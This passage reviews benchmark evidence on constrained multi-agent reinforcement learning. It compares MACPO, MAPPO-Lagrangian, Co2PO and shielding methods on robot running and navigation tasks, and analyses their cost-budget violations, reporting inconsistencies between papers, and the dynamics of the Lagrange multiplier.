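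The tests compared MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian with independent PPO, MAPPO and HAPPO, none of which has a cost budget, and ran each method five times. The paper discusses two earlier constrained methods for teams, CMIX and Safe Dec-PG, but does not test them. The comparison therefore shows only that methods with a budget incur less cost than methods that ignore costs.

MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian both reduced the cost to zero on the walking and running tasks and almost to zero on the peg task, while the other three methods stayed far over budget. MACPO's cost fell steadily, but MAPPO-Lagrangian's went over budget early in training before settling within it. MAPPO-Lagrangian usually earned more reward than MACPO, and on the ant tasks it also earned more than MAPPO. No method earned more than HAPPO on any task.

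These results have several gaps as a test of the theorem. The teams started over budget, a case the theorem does not cover, so the first part of each cost curve shows recovery. The rest of the curve could in principle show whether the average cost stayed within budget at every iteration, but averaging five runs can hide a bad one. For example, on the half-cheetah, where the budget is 5, four runs with a cost of 2 and one with a cost of 15 would average 4.6. Gu and colleagues do not count the iterations or episodes that went over budget. Their settings list 32 evaluation episodes, and even if none of these went over budget, the true share of episodes over budget could be as high as 9% (at 95% confidence).

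The peg task had a budget of 30, and a cost near zero doesn't show that a method can keep cost within 30 when exceeding it would bring more reward. The tasks also fall outside the cases where Lemma 4.3 holds. In the ant tasks, costs depend on the position of the robot's torso, which every agent's joints help move, so each agent affects the others' later costs.

Zhao and colleagues repeated part of these tests in 2023 with much looser budgets. They set each budget at half the cost that methods without a budget had reached after a million steps. The budgets were 25 for the chain of ants (up from 1 in 2021), 50 for the single ant (up from 0.2) and 30 for the half-cheetah (up from 5). MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian met these budgets too.

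MAPPO-Lagrangian took longer to get within budget on two robot-hand tasks, where the budgets were a quarter of the cost without constraints. When a hand had to reorient an object, the cost suddenly dropped and the reward suffered. Each plotted line is the median of five runs, so it could stay below the budget while up to two runs were over.

### Seven running tasks in Safety-Gymnasium

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, released a larger set of tasks together with SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms that includes MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. In the multi-agent running tasks, the agents again control parts of one robot. They earn reward for moving forward and incur costs for moving too fast. In other tasks, two robot hands pass a ball between them. In one version, a forefinger joint can move 20 degrees to either side, but moving it more than 10 degrees incurs a cost.

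The table gives the results for the running tasks. Costs are shown as multiples of the budget, so any value above 1 is a violation. Rewards are relative to MAPPO, which has no budget.

| Robot | Agents | MAPPO cost | MACPO cost | MAPPO-Lagrangian cost | MACPO reward | MAPPO-Lagrangian reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2 | 35.76 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Ant | 4 | 38.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
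| Half-cheetah | 2 | 39.02 | 1.28 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Half-cheetah | 6 | 39.23 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Hopper | 3 | 22.58 | 1.03 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Humanoid | 2 | 6.34 | 1.30 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Walker | 2 | 22.99 | 1.21 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

MACPO exceeded its budget by 3% to 30% on four of the seven tasks, while MAPPO-Lagrangian stayed within budget on all seven. Ji and colleagues write that all the safe algorithms kept their average costs within the limit on the running tasks, but these figures contradict that. On the hopper and the walker, MAPPO-Lagrangian earned more than twice MACPO's reward at lower cost. On the half-cheetah, MACPO earned about a third more reward than MAPPO-Lagrangian, but it was over budget in the two-agent version.

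These averages show little about the cost earlier in training. In single-agent tests, Ji and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian's cost swung further above and below the budget during training than CPO's. A controller that also reacts to how fast the cost is changing made large overruns less frequent. A Lagrangian method can therefore look better when judged by its final average cost than by its average cost at every iteration.

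### Five methods compared in February 2026

Patel and Truong used the same library to compare their method, Co2PO, with four others. They trained on four of the running tasks and on three navigation tasks called MultiGoal, in which agents move through a shared space with hazards. Each method had three runs of three million steps, with a budget of 25 per episode. The table shows final costs, peak costs and rewards averaged over the four running tasks, and the last column gives the range across them.

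| Method | Final cost | Peak cost, main text | Peak cost, from the appendix | Best reward within budget | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 525.34 | 855 | 557 | 866 | 50–76% |
| HAPPO | 536.05 | 792 | 621 | 1,023 | 54–82% |
| MACPO | 6.94 | 79 | 7.5 | 738 | 0–1% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1.54 | 2 | 3.5 | 1,593 | 0% |
| Co2PO | 12.30 | 231 | 137 | 1,709 | 29–45% |

The peak costs in the main text and the appendix don't agree. The main text gives MACPO an average peak of 79, but the appendix lists its peaks as 0, 1, 2 and 27. The main text may report the average of each run's peak, and the appendix the peak of the averaged runs. That would make the main text's figures higher, as they are for four of the methods, but MAPPO-Lagrangian's is lower. The appendix is more useful because it gives separate results for each task.

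MACPO's average final cost of 6.94 comes almost entirely from one task. With two or four agents, its final cost was between 0.48 and 1.47. On the half-cheetah with six agents, it was 25.29, which is over budget by much less than the standard deviation between runs (2.43).

The peaks in the appendix are also the closest these tests come to measuring the average cost at every iteration. MAPPO-Lagrangian's average cost was within budget at every evaluation on all four running tasks, and MACPO's was on three of them. However, the policies sampled their actions at random in training but not in evaluation, so costs during training may have been higher.

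The share of episodes over budget seems to include evaluations throughout training. MAPPO's final average cost on one task was 806, yet only 76% of its episodes there were over budget, presumably because its early policies were too slow to break the limit. Co2PO's final average cost was within budget on every running task, but between 29% and 45% of its episodes were over budget. Patel and Truong accept such violations early in training because these violations let the agents learn faster.

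These tests also differ from the theorem in applying the budget to the undiscounted total cost of an episode, which is stricter than applying it to the discounted total. With the tests' discount factor of 0.96 and a cost of at most 1 per step, the discounted total can never exceed 25, which is the budget. Every policy would therefore meet the discounted budget, even one that breaks the speed limit at every step (derived here).

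#### The MultiGoal tasks

Patel and Truong write that no method met the budget in any MultiGoal task, yet one of their tables lists rewards earned within budget there. The appendix shows that all of these rewards come from the easiest task. Every method had zero cost throughout that task, including the two without a budget, so it provides no evidence about their safety. In the other two tasks, no method met the budget at any evaluation, and every episode exceeded it.

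| Method | Final cost, middle task | Final reward, middle task | Final cost, hardest task | Final reward, hardest task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 78.21 | 1.66 | 83.46 | 1.60 |
| HAPPO | 47.38 | 8.84 | 86.57 | 3.72 |
| MACPO | 76.46 | −0.12 | 59.42 | −0.07 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 56.30 | 1.93 | 76.27 | 1.17 |
| Co2PO | 78.77 | 2.59 | 71.27 | 1.11 |

On the middle task, HAPPO had the lowest cost and the highest reward, although it ignores costs. MACPO got no reward on either task, and its final cost was still more than twice the budget. It may have spent much of its training on recovery steps, which ignore reward. Zhao and colleagues had noted that MACPO's updates often become infeasible and need such steps. Training may also have been too short, at three million steps, for any of these methods to learn the tasks.

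#### The same tasks in two studies

Ji and colleagues share four tasks and a code library with Patel and Truong, so the two sets of results should be similar. The table gives both sets as multiples of the budget.

| Robot | Agents | MACPO, Ji and colleagues | MACPO, Patel and Truong | MAPPO-Lagrangian, Ji and colleagues | MAPPO-Lagrangian, Patel and Truong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
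| Ant | 4 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Half-cheetah | 2 | 1.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Half-cheetah | 6 | 0.37 | 1.01 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

MAPPO-Lagrangian used less than a tenth of its budget every time. MACPO's results on the half-cheetah reversed between 2023 and 2026. The two-agent team was over budget in 2023 and far below it in 2026, while the six-agent team was under budget in 2023 and over it in 2026. Different settings or training lengths could explain this, and so could chance, with only a few runs. Either way, a single benchmark cannot establish which tasks MACPO will complete within budget.

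### A cost limit of zero

A budget of zero rules out violations in single episodes as well as on average. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) compares 15 variants of learning methods on six tasks under this budget. In one task, trains have to pass each other on a single track without getting stuck. In another, warehouse robots must not block a teammate that is carrying a requested shelf.

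Their own method uses shields, programs that remove unsafe actions before an agent can choose them. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the combination (1,1) is unsafe. If each agent's shield must guarantee safety whatever the other agent does, both shields must forbid 1. But if the second agent promises always to choose 0, the first agent's shield can allow 1. Before training, a program checks each set of such promises as a whole and keeps only the sets that guarantee safety. On the largest tasks it considered up to 12,001 sets and approved up to 390. As long as the model used for the check is correct, every episode under an approved set is safe, including those during training.

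The unshielded methods included MAPPO, independent PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, and an independent version of CPO, with three runs of a million steps each. Adalat and colleagues plot these methods' violations but give no totals or rates, so there are no numbers to compare with those above. They did not test MACPO or MAPPO-Lagrangian.

The settings show why a limit of zero is hard for the two constrained methods. The Lagrange multiplier starts at zero, so the agents ignore costs until the first violation. After that the multiplier can only rise, because the cost is never below the limit. Independent CPO uses a learned predictor that adds a cost when a violation seems likely within the next 20 steps, much like the cost shaping of 2017. The predictor gives an earlier warning, but it also has to learn from violations.

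### Why MAPPO-Lagrangian can look safer than MACPO

The theorem doesn't cover either program, so MAPPO-Lagrangian's better record on the running tasks doesn't contradict it. The record still needs explaining because, of the two, only MACPO checks its budget before accepting an update.

One reason is that MACPO leaves no margin for error. Whenever a faster gait earns more reward, it moves toward a policy whose estimated cost equals the budget, so the true cost will often land slightly above the limit even if the estimates are right on average. Three of its four overruns in the tests by Ji and colleagues were between 21% and 30%, which suggests that the estimates were also too low or the steps too long. MAPPO-Lagrangian does not target a cost equal to the budget. It penalizes every unit of cost as long as its multiplier is positive, even when most of the budget is unused.

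The multiplier should fall when there is slack, but with Patel and Truong's settings it moves even more slowly than in 2021. It again starts at 0.78, with a learning rate of 0.00001. If the program follows the printed update rule and collects 16,000 steps per round, it updates the multiplier about 3,750 times during training. A constant slack of 23.5 units, roughly what MAPPO-Lagrangian had on the running tasks, would then lower the multiplier only from 0.78 to about 0.74 (derived here). The method therefore stays cautious even with about 94% of its budget unused.

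The same slow multiplier is a disadvantage when its initial value is too low. On the harder MultiGoal tasks, MAPPO-Lagrangian ended between 31 and 51 units over budget. Even if it had been that far over throughout training, the multiplier would have risen by less than 0.08, so it could barely correct a low initial value. The slow multiplier cannot be the only cause of the failure, since every other method also failed on these tasks.

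Tuning also affects the comparison. Zhao and colleagues chose MAPPO-Lagrangian's initial multiplier separately for each type of task, but used one set of values for MACPO on all the walking and running robots. Patel and Truong used the library's standard settings for the older methods where available. Their own method had an actor learning rate more than five times that of MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, so its 7% lead in reward over MAPPO-Lagrangian may not come from communication alone.

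Step size is a plausible cause of MACPO's overruns, because a larger team can change its joint policy more in each round, but the evidence is mixed. In 2026, the only running task on which MACPO exceeded the budget was the six-agent half-cheetah, which is consistent with this explanation. In the results of Ji and colleagues, however, MACPO exceeded the budget on the two-agent half-cheetah but not on the six-agent one.

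The choice of tasks also favors a fixed penalty. A running robot can avoid costs by slowing down, and one moderate penalty is enough for it to learn to do so. The fixed penalty loses this advantage when safety depends on how separate agents coordinate. Neither method met the budget on the two harder MultiGoal tasks, and each had the lower cost on one of them.

It would be fairer to compare the two methods' rewards when they use a similar share of the budget, or their costs when they earn similar rewards. MACPO could lower its costs by aiming below the budget as a safety margin. If it had aimed for three quarters of the budget in the tests by Ji and colleagues and overrun that target by the same percentages, it would have finished within the real budget on all seven tasks, probably with somewhat less reward.
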